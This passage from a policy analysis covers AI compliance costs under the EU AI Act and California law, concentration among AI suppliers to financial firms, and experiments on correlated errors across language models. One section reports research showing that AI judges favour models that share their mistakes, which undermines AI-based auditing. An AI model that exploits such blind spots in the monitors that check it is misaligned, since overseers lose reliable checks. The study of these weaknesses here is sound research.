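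If the lender fine-tunes the product on its own loan records, it has nine duties, provided the vendor foresaw such training and covered it in its compliance check. Otherwise, if the training affects compliance, the lender also takes on the provider's twelve duties. It also takes on those twelve if it fine-tunes a general-purpose model for loan screening.

If the lender builds its own model, it has all 21 duties from the start.

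| What the lender does | Deployer duties | Provider duties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a vendor's product unchanged | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Fine-tunes it as the vendor planned | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Makes a substantial modification, or adapts a general-purpose model | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Builds its own model | 9 | 12 | 21 |

This count covers legal headings, not the work each one requires. Some of the twelve take an afternoon, such as putting an address on the product, while the quality management system has thirteen parts, from data handling to staff accountability. The total of 21 overstates the work for a lender that follows instructions it wrote itself.

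EU financial law already governs the internal organisation of some lenders, such as banks. Under the Act, these lenders meet ten of the thirteen parts of the required quality management system by complying with that law. They must still meet the requirements for risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting. Becoming a provider may therefore be cheaper for a regulated bank than for a software start-up with no such system, even though the rule is supposed to drive deployers to outside vendors. The start-up's burden also affects small lenders, because they buy their software from firms like it.

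The Act can also force many deployers to stop at once. A provider that finds its system does not comply must fix, withdraw, disable or recall it, and a deployer with reason to think the system is dangerous must suspend its use. If a hundred lenders use the same system and it has to be shut off, they all stop together, much as parents across the US lost access to one maker's formula when a single plant closed. That may still be better than all of them continuing to use a dangerous system, but the rule itself would cause the joint failure.

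### Where the cost figures come from

Most published cost figures come from a single study, the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). CEPS, a Brussels think tank, did the research with two consultancies before the EU AI Act was final. They listed the tasks that five planned requirements would create (on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy), then estimated how much staff time each task would take and what that time would cost. For a firm that had been doing none of these tasks, the total came to 17% of the cost of an AI system.

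Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, a report for the Center for Data Innovation, put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years and predicted almost 20% less investment in AI. The researchers behind the 17% figure objected in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). They suspected that Mueller had multiplied 17% by an upper estimate of all AI investment, although they had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. Most firms would also be doing some of the work already, such as checking that their system is accurate. Applying the 10% alone would reduce the €31 billion to about €3 billion.

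The second disputed number is €400,000, the claimed cost for a small firm with one high-risk product. CEPS had estimated that a new quality management system would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, and it thinks Mueller added the upper figure to one year's maintenance. The cost falls only on providers that lack such a system. But Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, applied the figure to a typical smaller firm that *deploys* a high-risk system.

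The Commission's cost estimate also had a weakness. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff left out the quality management system because most companies making AI already had one. That may be true of established software firms, but it is much less likely of the firms in question here, such as a 40-person lender or a new start-up. Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (2021) notes that the Commission relied on the study but excluded some of its cost categories, so the two documents need separate treatment. Mueller's report had confused them, a complaint that a Commission official also made to Tech Monitor.

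Neither side's totals reveal much about how compliance costs differ between small and large firms. The consultancy Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022) notes that the compliance cost was calculated as a fixed share of the AI market's value. Under that assumption, every firm pays the same share of what it spends, so the 17% figure would not reveal even a large disadvantage for small firms. Intellera instead modelled a company with 150 employees, €23.2 million in revenue and about €3.4 million spent on AI development. CEPS's cost range for a quality management system comes to roughly 8% to 12% of that company's AI budget in the first year. For a company ten times the size with the same system, it would be about 1%.

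CEPS's range improves on the earlier build-or-buy calculation, which assumed a compliance cost of €200,000 a year. With the set-up cost spread over five years and maintenance added, the cost is between €110,000 and €137,000 a year. A lender with 10,000 applications a year that built its own model would pay €11 to €14 per application. A vendor with 20 such lenders as customers would pay about 60 cents, and a vendor with 1,000 would pay about one cent. Buying is therefore much cheaper than building, but the small vendor's cost is less than a euro per application above the large vendor's, a difference many lenders would accept for a product that suited them better.

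*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeat the 17% and the €400,000 as upper limits, and neither contains a new measurement. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry lobby, gives a newer total for the AI Act of €3.3 billion a year in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. That is several times what the corrected 2021 figure implies, though growth in AI spending since then explains at least some of the difference. The same lobby puts the cost of EU cybersecurity rules at €60.2 billion a year, about eighteen times as much. If AI rules push firms towards large vendors through cost alone, cybersecurity rules should already have done so on a much bigger scale.

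### Frontier duties next to the cost of training

The compliance burden is different for the companies that train the largest models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), from a non-profit that argued for stricter rules on these models, estimated the cost of complying with the toughest draft then under negotiation. It assumed five extra staff for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, a paid outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documents and quality management. The compliance costs in euros below are the sum of these three components. The analysis compared the total with the investment needed to build the model, including buying chips.

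| Training operations | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| About 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

From the top row to the bottom, investment grows 33-fold while the compliance cost less than doubles. These duties are therefore a fixed cost, which favours large developers, but the amounts are too small to matter much. On the bottom-row estimate, a developer just over California's $500 million revenue threshold would spend about 0.3% of its revenue on compliance, too little to give it a reason to stay below the threshold.

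The estimate is less reliable for smaller developers. The Future Society assumed labour costs of €41 million for every model size, based on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. A laboratory that spent only €5 million on labour to train a model with 10²⁴ operations would spend about 3.4% of its investment on compliance instead of 1.34%. The evaluation budget also looks low for 2026, when outside evaluators and regulators expect much more than they did in 2023. If compliance costs were ten times higher, they would take about 14% of the investment in the smallest model and 0.7% in the largest. But a model trained with 10²⁴ operations is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and far below the American ones, so its developer avoids the heaviest duties unless regulators designate the model individually.

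### What small firms say, and what nobody has observed

There appears to be no empirical study of deployers switching AI vendors because of an AI rule. There could hardly be one yet, because the EU duties that would give a lender a reason to switch start in December 2027, and the American frontier laws impose no duties on deployers. Researchers who want to measure how firms react to the EU deadline, as others did for the GDPR, should record which vendors firms use now.

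The available evidence consists of interviews, consultations and lobbying. The German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute interviewed 23 European AI providers, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. *Making digital regulation work* reports that the providers complained about the recurring cost of following the technical standards, the short time they would have to apply them, and their unequal say in the drafting. The last complaint fits the theory that standards come to favour whoever writes them. But the interviewees develop AI, so their answers do not show what a lender or a clinic that uses AI would do.

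An older consultation suggests less concern about cost. When the Commission asked for comments on its plans in 2020, 84% of the 408 position papers it received did not explicitly mention such concerns. At least 11% raised compliance costs in general. This is weak evidence that firms were unworried, because the respondents were commenting on a loose proposal rather than on costs they expected to pay.

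ACT, a trade group for small developers, reports in *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026) that its members found the high-risk duties disproportionate. It thinks the Omnibus deals with several of their concerns but leaves gaps.

Ni (2026) reports in *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* that American community banks rely on outside vendors to keep up with AI, and that their executives want regulators to set standards to account for the added risk. McKenzie (2026) explains why a bank might want this in an opinion article, *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*. The bank answers for decisions made by systems that it did not design and cannot see into. Without a common standard, each bank has to question each vendor on its own.

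These banks already depend on vendors, and the United States has nothing like the EU's high-risk duties, so at least some of the dependence that critics expect AI rules to cause exists without them. A standard could still change that dependence. A list of approved vendors could let a small bank choose an unknown one, or it could be so short that every bank chose the same vendor.

Firms may also arrange their use of AI so that the rule does not apply. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that high costs and heavy fines encourage companies to follow the letter of the AI Act while avoiding as much of it as they can. A lender, for example, might describe its tool as a document reader that only helps an employee decide. Avoiding the rule this way would not increase concentration, but it would not improve safety either.

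### The argument between critics and defenders

CEPS replied to Mueller that the expensive quality management system is a duty of providers, not deployers. Critics concerned about concentration could argue from the corrected cost figures that the rules reward firms for buying AI systems instead of building them.

Defenders of the Act can reply that it also makes it easier to buy from a small vendor. It requires every provider to give deployers the same kinds of information, including the system's accuracy and known risks, so a lender can compare an unfamiliar vendor with a famous one more easily than today. Companies that supply a model or tool for a high-risk system must also agree in writing to give the provider the information it needs. A small software company that builds on a large developer's model would struggle to negotiate that right alone.

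A small software vendor still has to cover the fixed cost. The figures above suggest that a vendor with 20 lenders can, but one with two or three customers would pay €37,000 or more a year per customer. That makes it hard to start a new vendor, which concentrates the market more slowly and less visibly than driving out existing ones. On this evidence, the Act probably pushes small firms to buy software instead of building it. It is unclear whether it pushes them to the largest vendors. That depends mostly on how much of the estimated cost small vendors actually have to pay.

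The American frontier laws have caused less disagreement than one might expect. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, although both think tanks often oppose regulation. Both accept a law that reaches very few companies. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* puts the number at five to eight, though it also wrongly states that no current model comes near the law's computing threshold.

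Compliance also costs little because the rules require little. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that California law sets no standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Developers mostly describe their own safety work, which is cheap. The requirements could grow, since in September 2026 the governor told state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent checks, auditors working inside AI companies, and emergency shutdown powers. Checks and auditors would raise the fixed cost of compliance. Using a shutdown power on a widely used model would cut off every customer at once. Lawmakers could reduce that harm by requiring notice or a fallback model wherever the danger allows it.

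### Thresholds, exemptions and standard documents

California and New York protect small firms by leaving them out. Critics of an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, feared that a fixed computing threshold would come to cover routine development and miss smaller models that reach dangerous abilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A forecast cited by JD Supra, a legal news site, puts the number of models above 10²⁶ operations at about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The revenue test reduces the first problem, since a small developer that crosses the computing threshold has only the lighter duties, and the state must review the definitions every year. But if capable models keep needing less computing to train, the threshold will increasingly exempt the models that safety rules are for.

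Differences between state laws could also add to the fixed cost, because a developer would have to prepare separate documents for each state. New York avoided most of this by copying California's thresholds. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would go further by overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

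The EU gives small firms lighter paperwork but does not exempt them from the high-risk duties. They can use a short form for the technical documentation, which inspectors must accept, though the Commission still has to design it. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* also lists a simpler quality management system and capped fines. The cap may matter more than the forms if AI deployers fear unlikely fines as much as website operators did under the GDPR. But the Act still requires the same rigour and level of protection from providers of every size, so small firms may save little on the quality management system, the expensive part.

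The Omnibus extended this relief to "small mid-cap" companies, which have just outgrown the legal definition of a small or medium-sized firm. Lawmakers wanted to keep growing firms from immediately facing the rules for large ones. Costs still jump at a threshold instead of rising gradually, but companies now reach that threshold at a size where they can better afford it.

The Act's exemption for AI systems under free and open-source licences doesn't help the lender, because it doesn't cover high-risk systems. The duty to sign a written agreement with suppliers has its own open-source exemption, but that excludes general-purpose models. On a literal reading, a lender that downloads an open model and builds a screening tool on it needs an agreement with the model's developer, who may have no interest in signing one. A commercial provider has a legal department and a standard contract. Open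 models are the cheapest way for a small firm to avoid depending on a large provider, so this requirement works against diversity more directly than most of the costs above.

Systems on the market before the new deadline have to comply only after a significant change to their design, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A vendor that sells an old loan-screening tool in 2028 could therefore avoid costs that a new competitor must pay, as long as it doesn't significantly change the tool's design. This gives established vendors an advantage and discourages them from making major improvements to their products.

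Standard documents should help small firms most, because filling in a form takes less legal advice than interpreting a law. The EU's AI Office, which helps enforce the Act, must produce a questionnaire for the fundamental rights assessment and may publish model contract terms. Technical standards also reduce the need for legal advice, and their delay hurt small firms in particular. The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk duties only once the standards were ready, but the Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. If the standards are late again, large companies can pay lawyers to work out how to comply without them, and small firms will probably buy from those companies.

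In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an impact assessment that its provider has already carried out. This saves a lender weeks of work and makes vendors with finished assessments more attractive. But lenders that rely on the same assessment will all miss the same problems if the assessment missed them. Regulators could preserve most of the time savings and more of the variety in lenders' assessments by letting lenders reuse the vendor's description of the system while still requiring each one to test the system on its own applicants.

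## How concentrated AI supply is and what drives it

Small firms that react to AI rules by buying software instead of building it will join a market that already has a few large suppliers. How much the rules could increase concentration depends on its current level, which differs between consumers, ordinary businesses and banks, and between models and the cloud services they run on.

### Who uses which provider

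Estimates of consumer market share often rely on web traffic. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Korinek and Vipra estimated chatbots' shares from visits to their websites in July 2023, when OpenAI was the clear leader. The share for Microsoft's chatbot is rough because they had to infer its visits from the growth in traffic to Microsoft's search engine. Consumer shares measure popularity, but they are a poor guide to whether organisations would fail together, because a consumer who can switch chatbots in a minute hardly depends on any one of them.

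Official European statistics on businesses in general cover AI users, not their suppliers. About 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, about 6.5 percentage points more than in 2024, according to Eurostat figures in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Most European firms therefore did not yet depend directly on AI suppliers, however few there were.

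Finance has better figures because supervisors and researchers ask firms about their suppliers. For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF) asked firms in rich and poorer countries whose foundation models they used. Firms could name several providers. The table separates fintechs (technology firms that sell financial services) from traditional institutions such as banks.

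| Provider | All financial firms (342) | Fintechs (198) | Traditional institutions (144) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 76% | 85% | 64% |
| Google | 57% | 64% | 47% |
| Anthropic | 35% | 42% | 24% |
| Meta | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 15% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 15% | 19% | 10% |
| Amazon | 11% | 13% | 9% |
| No foundation model | 5% | 2% | 9% |

If each link between a firm and a provider counts as one unit, as in the GDPR study of websites, the twelve providers in the survey have an HHI of about 1,540, just inside the "moderately concentrated" band of the 2010 US merger guidelines. OpenAI has only about 28% of the links, but a failure there would affect 76% of the firms. Firms that use foundation models have about three providers each, and the percentages imply that at least 38% of all the firms use both OpenAI and Google. The survey doesn't show how many of those firms could move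 work from one to the other in an emergency. For example, a bank may use one model for programming and another for customer letters, with no backup for either.

In these percentages, a firm that lets a few employees try a chatbot counts the same as one that runs its fraud checks on a model. CCAF also warns that the shares will have shifted in the months since firms answered.

Firms can also depend on a model provider through their software vendors, as in the loan-screening example. Of the 615 organisations that answered the question, 423 used OpenAI. Subtracting the financial firms and regulators leaves 143, presumably the survey's AI vendors, and 100 of those used OpenAI.

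The last two columns allow a weak test of the claim that rules push firms towards the largest providers. Regulators generally supervise banks and insurers more closely than fintechs, so if the claim is right, banks and insurers should have more concentrated choices. But for the ten providers that CCAF lists for both groups, the HHI is almost the same, at about 1,690 among traditional institutions and 1,720 among fintechs. Traditional institutions do use fewer providers, 2.2 on average against 2.9, so they have fewer alternatives at hand. The test is weak because the groups differ in many other ways, and regulators supervise some fintechs as closely as banks.

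The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a survey of 196 firms by the central bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems these firms reported, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) and Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026).

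The increase was larger for the systems that firms consider most important. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the outside share of these systems rose from 35% to 53% in two years. In 2024 firms bought their important systems about as often as the rest, and now they buy the important ones more often than the rest. Only 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of the AI they buy, compared with 77% for the AI they build, and 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and contracts.

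The cloud layer is more concentrated than the model layer. The three largest suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that UK firms reported in 2026, so the HHI is at least 2,080, the value if the three are equal in size and all the others are tiny. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) has the nearest UK figure for models. The top three had 44%, so the HHI is between 650 and 1,940. But foundation models made up only 17% of AI uses in 2024, and the rest included many specialised models from small suppliers. In 2026, generative AI, which mostly runs on foundation models, made up 56% of systems. A firm that replaces a specialist fraud model with a general-purpose one moves to a market with fewer suppliers, regardless of what the law requires.

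The European Central Bank (ECB) has similar worries about the euro area. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026) draws on surveys and on evidence from banks and investment funds. According to EconoTimes, the paper warns that institutions can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks, and that banks are exposed through other companies whose businesses AI is changing. If a bank and its borrowers rely on the same provider, an outage could stop the bank's systems and the borrowers' income on the same day. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), where the paper appeared, attributes part of the operational risk to "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers."

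The paper also recommends collecting better data on AI use. CCAF found that only a fraction of financial regulators collect data on which outside AI suppliers their firms depend on, and nearly half have no plans to start within two years. Without that data, supervisors cannot calculate how many banks the failure of one model would affect.

### Why frontier models favour a few companies

Korinek and Vipra explain concentration without reference to compliance costs. A provider pays a large sum to train a model, a smaller one for each version it adapts to a customer, and very little for each use. Suppose training costs €400 million and each query costs €0.001 to run. A provider that handles 200 billion queries pays €0.003 per query in total. A newcomer that handles 20 billion pays €0.021, seven times as much. Complying with the frontier safety rules would add less than a hundredth of a cent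 to the newcomer's cost per query, even on the highest estimate in the previous section.

The same arithmetic limits how many providers can survive. Suppose customers pay €10 billion a year more than it costs to run their queries, and each provider must spend €2 billion a year to keep its model among the best. Then at most five providers can break even. If demand doubles and the €2 billion stays the same, ten can break even. But if providers spend the extra revenue on training bigger models, the cost of keeping up doubles too, and the limit is still five. A growing market may therefore stay concentrated.

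Korinek and Vipra add economies of scope, meaning that one company can develop several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies could. Computing power, data and skilled researchers are also scarce, so even a well-funded newcomer may not get enough chips. Companies that start early have a large advantage, but they have to keep investing to maintain it.

They conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than two. They expect intense competition among less capable models, which are probably good enough for a lender that needs to read payslips. A bank searching its software for security holes may want the best model available.

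Some people in finance also attribute concentration to the technology itself. The Bank of England's AI Consortium, a group that includes UK financial leaders, found that it "arises from underlying characteristics" of AI, according to Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience*. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, ranked concentration and entry barriers second in importance among the features of AI that can worsen such threats, after the difficulty of monitoring AI (ESRB, 2025).

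Korinek and Vipra list lobbying among the ways established providers might keep rivals out, which gives some support to critics of regulation. High training costs could create a few large companies, which could then lobby for rules that suit them. Those rules would protect concentration that already existed, as the SEC's 1975 decision probably did for credit ratings.

### Why a lead may not last

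Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering 75% of questions correctly on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. With prices falling this fast, a company that leads at one level of capability can't charge much for that level for long.

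Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they look, because even a monopolist cuts its price if its costs fall far enough. They can also make firms more dependent on providers. In the earlier build-or-buy example, a firm needed 100 million queries a year before running its own model paid off. If all prices and the saving per query fall 13-fold, the firm needs 1.3 billion, because the compliance cost stays the same: lawyers and auditors don't get cheaper with computing. A rule that hardly affects the choice today could therefore decide it in a few years, at least for firms whose use of AI grows more slowly than its price falls.

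Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own or rented machines, are the main alternative to the large providers. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, which is the relevant figure for a bank that won't use Chinese models. For most office work, a delay of three or six months hardly matters.

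Few financial firms seem to take advantage of this. In the CCAF survey, 20% used Meta's models, which have mostly been open-weight, and 15% used DeepSeek's, while 76% used OpenAI's. Use of Meta and DeepSeek was higher in emerging and developing economies, at 24% and 18% of firms, than in advanced economies, at 15% and 11%. Running a model also takes staff, and 38% of the financial firms with fewer than 50 employees had only one person dedicated to AI.

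The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it, raise its price or switch it off once firms have downloaded it. But those firms still share the model's mistakes and may run it on the same cloud.

DeepSeek's rapid growth is better evidence than its present share that new suppliers can enter the market. CCAF dates DeepSeek's public launch to late 2024 or early 2025, and by the time of the survey more financial firms used it than used Amazon's models. However, DeepSeek had the advantage of giving its model away.

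Switching is technically easy because the large providers' application programming interfaces (APIs), through which software sends requests to a model, work in much the same way. A developer can often connect a program to another model by changing little of the code. Most of the work comes afterwards, when the firm has to test the new model, rewrite instructions that suited the old one and document the change. CCAF asked AI vendors how long their financial customers take from starting a purchase to full use. A third said three months or less, another third said four to six months, and 11% said more than a year, mainly vendors that serve insurers or build specialised systems. These figures are for first installations, and a replacement may go faster, but a bank whose provider fails will not be able to replace it within a few days.

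techUK, a trade association for technology companies, wants to make switching easier. Its paper *AI and the Sovereignty Dividend* (November 2026) argues that UK finance doesn't need to own its technology if it has control over it and a choice of suppliers. According to Business Quarter, the recommendations include flexible system designs that let a firm change its supplier without replacing everything, and contracts that cover what happens if a provider withdraws a model. techUK also wants less duplication in the checks that financial firms make on suppliers, which could help smaller developers. If a small developer has to answer a different long questionnaire from each of twenty banks, it pays a fixed cost twenty times, and it may give up after the third. Financial firms already owe their supervisors such checks under general outsourcing rules, so a safety rule that gave them a common standard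 could lower this cost.

### Before and after the rules

Concentration in the AI market appeared before safety rules did, so the rules probably didn't cause it. Korinek and Vipra described significant concentration in mid-2023, a year before the EU AI Act entered into force and two years before its first duties on model developers applied. California's law took effect in January 2026. Companies could have reacted to the rules in advance, but most websites waited until the last few days before the GDPR took effect to respond, and it's hard to see why AI customers would have reacted years early.

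The UK offers a second check because it has no equivalent of the AI Act. The share of AI systems that its financial firms buy from outside rose by 16 percentage points between 2022 and 2024 and by 6 points between 2024 and 2026. Most of the increase therefore came before the EU's duties on model developers took effect. The comparison is rough because some UK firms also operate in the EU and different firms answered the survey each time.

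Two figures have moved in the direction critics would expect. The top three cloud suppliers' share rose from 73% in 2024 to 79% in 2026, though the regulators worded the two measures differently. The jump from 35% to 53% among the most important systems is more interesting, because the GDPR evidence suggests that a rule affects the riskiest uses first. But no AI safety law explains why UK banks in particular would have changed suppliers in those two years, while the spread of generative AI does, because firms rarely train such models themselves.

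The market for AI models seems to have become less concentrated, if anything. OpenAI led clearly in 2023, and by the 2026 survey more than half of financial firms also used Google and a third used Anthropic. The 2023 and 2026 measures differ too much to calculate the size of the change.

The timing test shows that the rules did not create the concentration among model developers, but not whether they will add to it. The duties most likely to change a small lender's behaviour are those on high-risk uses, which don't start until December 2027, so any effect on loan-screening software would still be to come.

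### When developers restrict access themselves

A company can also reduce the supply of AI for safety reasons without a law requiring it. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

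This restriction removes no supplier for general work. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable on its combined index of benchmarks, so customers can choose between at least two suppliers of top models. For the restricted abilities, the number of suppliers depends on whether the customer is approved. An approved security team can use other developers' models as well as Mythos, but Anthropic can end its access to Mythos. A team without approval has one supplier fewer, and open-weight alternatives are further behind in cybersecurity than in most fields. Epoch AI put the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months in October 2026.

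Some US lenders had access to an earlier restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, while European banks were excluded from testing it, according to FStech's *ECB summons bank leaders to urgent meeting on AI-driven cybersecurity risks*. The ECB encouraged the US lenders to share what they had found. European banks in effect depended on their competitors' goodwill for this capability.

Anthropic went further on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Its existing models stay on sale, so customers lose nothing at first. But if OpenAI releases a better model during the pause, the strongest capabilities could be publicly available from one company instead of two, unless Google or another developer catches up. If open-weight developers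 stay three months behind, they will match Fable 5.2 around February 2027, and customers could then download a model of that ability.

A law that made every developer hold back equally would give the public weaker models but leave the same number of companies to choose from. When one company holds back alone, its customers move to companies that don't, and the top of the market becomes more concentrated. But a model that only a few hundred approved organisations can use will not disable thousands of firms when it fails.

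## Experiments on whether different models make the same mistakes

The claim that fewer AI vendors means more joint failures assumes that customers of different vendors would fail separately. Researchers can test this for wrong answers by giving many models the same questions, counting how often two models are wrong together, and comparing the count with what chance would produce.

### What chance would produce

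Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 80 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second model should miss about 20% of the 20 questions that the first got wrong, or 4. If it misses many more than 4 of them, the models tend to fail on the same questions.

| Out of 100 questions | Unrelated mistakes | Related mistakes (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 70 |
| Only one right | 32 | 20 |
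| Both wrong | 4 | 10 |

If the two error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between the errors is ρ, both models are wrong on a share p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)) of the questions. Here that is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so 10 joint failures mean a correlation of 0.375. Two such models can share at most 20 failures, when they miss exactly the same questions.

On a multiple-choice test, researchers can also check whether the models choose the same wrong answer. With four options, three of them wrong, unrelated models would choose the same wrong answer on a third of the questions they both get wrong, or about 1.3 questions in 100. If the models in the right-hand column do so on 6 of their 10 joint failures, the rate is 4.5 times higher. This matters to a lender that uses one model to check another, because the lender would notice a problem if the answers differed but could mistake matching wrong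 answers for confirmation.

### Results from public leaderboards

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, applied this test to the answers behind two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
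| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance would predict. Sharing a developer raised the rate of agreement on wrong answers by 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and by 2 points on HELM. Sharing a base architecture, which Kim and colleagues could check only on Hugging Face, added 8 points.

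Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM. In the researchers' regression, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong, compared with 60% for an average pair. A lender that buys from two leading companies therefore gets less variety, but also fewer mistakes, than one that buys from two mediocre companies.

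Buyers can also be wrong to assume that models from different companies make different mistakes. A Google model and one from Writer, a smaller AI company, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the two models' differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure probably overstates how strongly the models' mistakes are correlated, because an unusual human rating shifts every model's difference by the same amount.

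Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a single measure of similarity from the same idea. It takes the agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement expected by chance given their accuracy, and divides by the most that could remain:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Unrelated models score 0 and identical ones score 1. In the example with four options, chance agreement is 64% plus a third of 4%, or 65.3%. Observed agreement is 70% plus the 6% of questions with the same wrong answer, or 76%. The score is 0.107/0.347, or about 0.31. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so two models that are each almost evenly split between the same two answers count as similar even if they choose different ones.

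Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its own band. On both benchmarks, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key could produce some of the same trend. Where the key is wrong, the best models will all give the right answer and be marked as making the same mistake, while weaker models will give varied answers. Neither study rules this out, though a handful of bad entries could hardly explain agreement at two or three times the chance rate.

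The shared mistakes also affect how well one AI model can check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A safety rule that accepts an AI auditor would have this weakness even if the auditor came from a rival company.

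### Hard questions or shared flaws

Two models can fail together even if they have nothing in common, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose both models always get 50 of the 100 questions right, and each gets 60% of the other 50 right, so each is 80% accurate overall. If their mistakes on the hard questions are unrelated, both fail on an average of 50 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8 questions. That is twice the 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 we would get by multiplying their overall error rates.

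Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the HELM and Hugging Face data in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Nikhil Garg had also worked on Kim's study, which the paper criticised. They used a method from educational testing to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then measured how much agreement these estimates left unexplained. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

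Jo and colleagues demonstrate a weakness in this method. It estimates how hard each question is from the models' own results, so if every model has learned the same falsehood, the question about it will look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the models seemed unrelated. As they added models from other companies, the correlation between OpenAI's models reappeared. They conclude that the HELM data are not enough to tell whether its models share flaws. On Hugging Face, models fell into clusters that matched their developers and families more than their skills, so some of the similarity there is real.

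Which explanation is right should matter to a regulator, though it doesn't to a lender with a misread payslip, because both models are wrong either way. If some payslips are hard to read, a third vendor would add little protection, losing one would do little harm, and it would be better to send such files to a person. If the mistake comes from shared training data or a common ancestor model, a model that shared neither would catch it, and a rule that drove that model off the market would make joint failures more likely.

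### Newer models

The models in the 2025 studies are now old. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers in June 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4, and counted the questions that every model failed.

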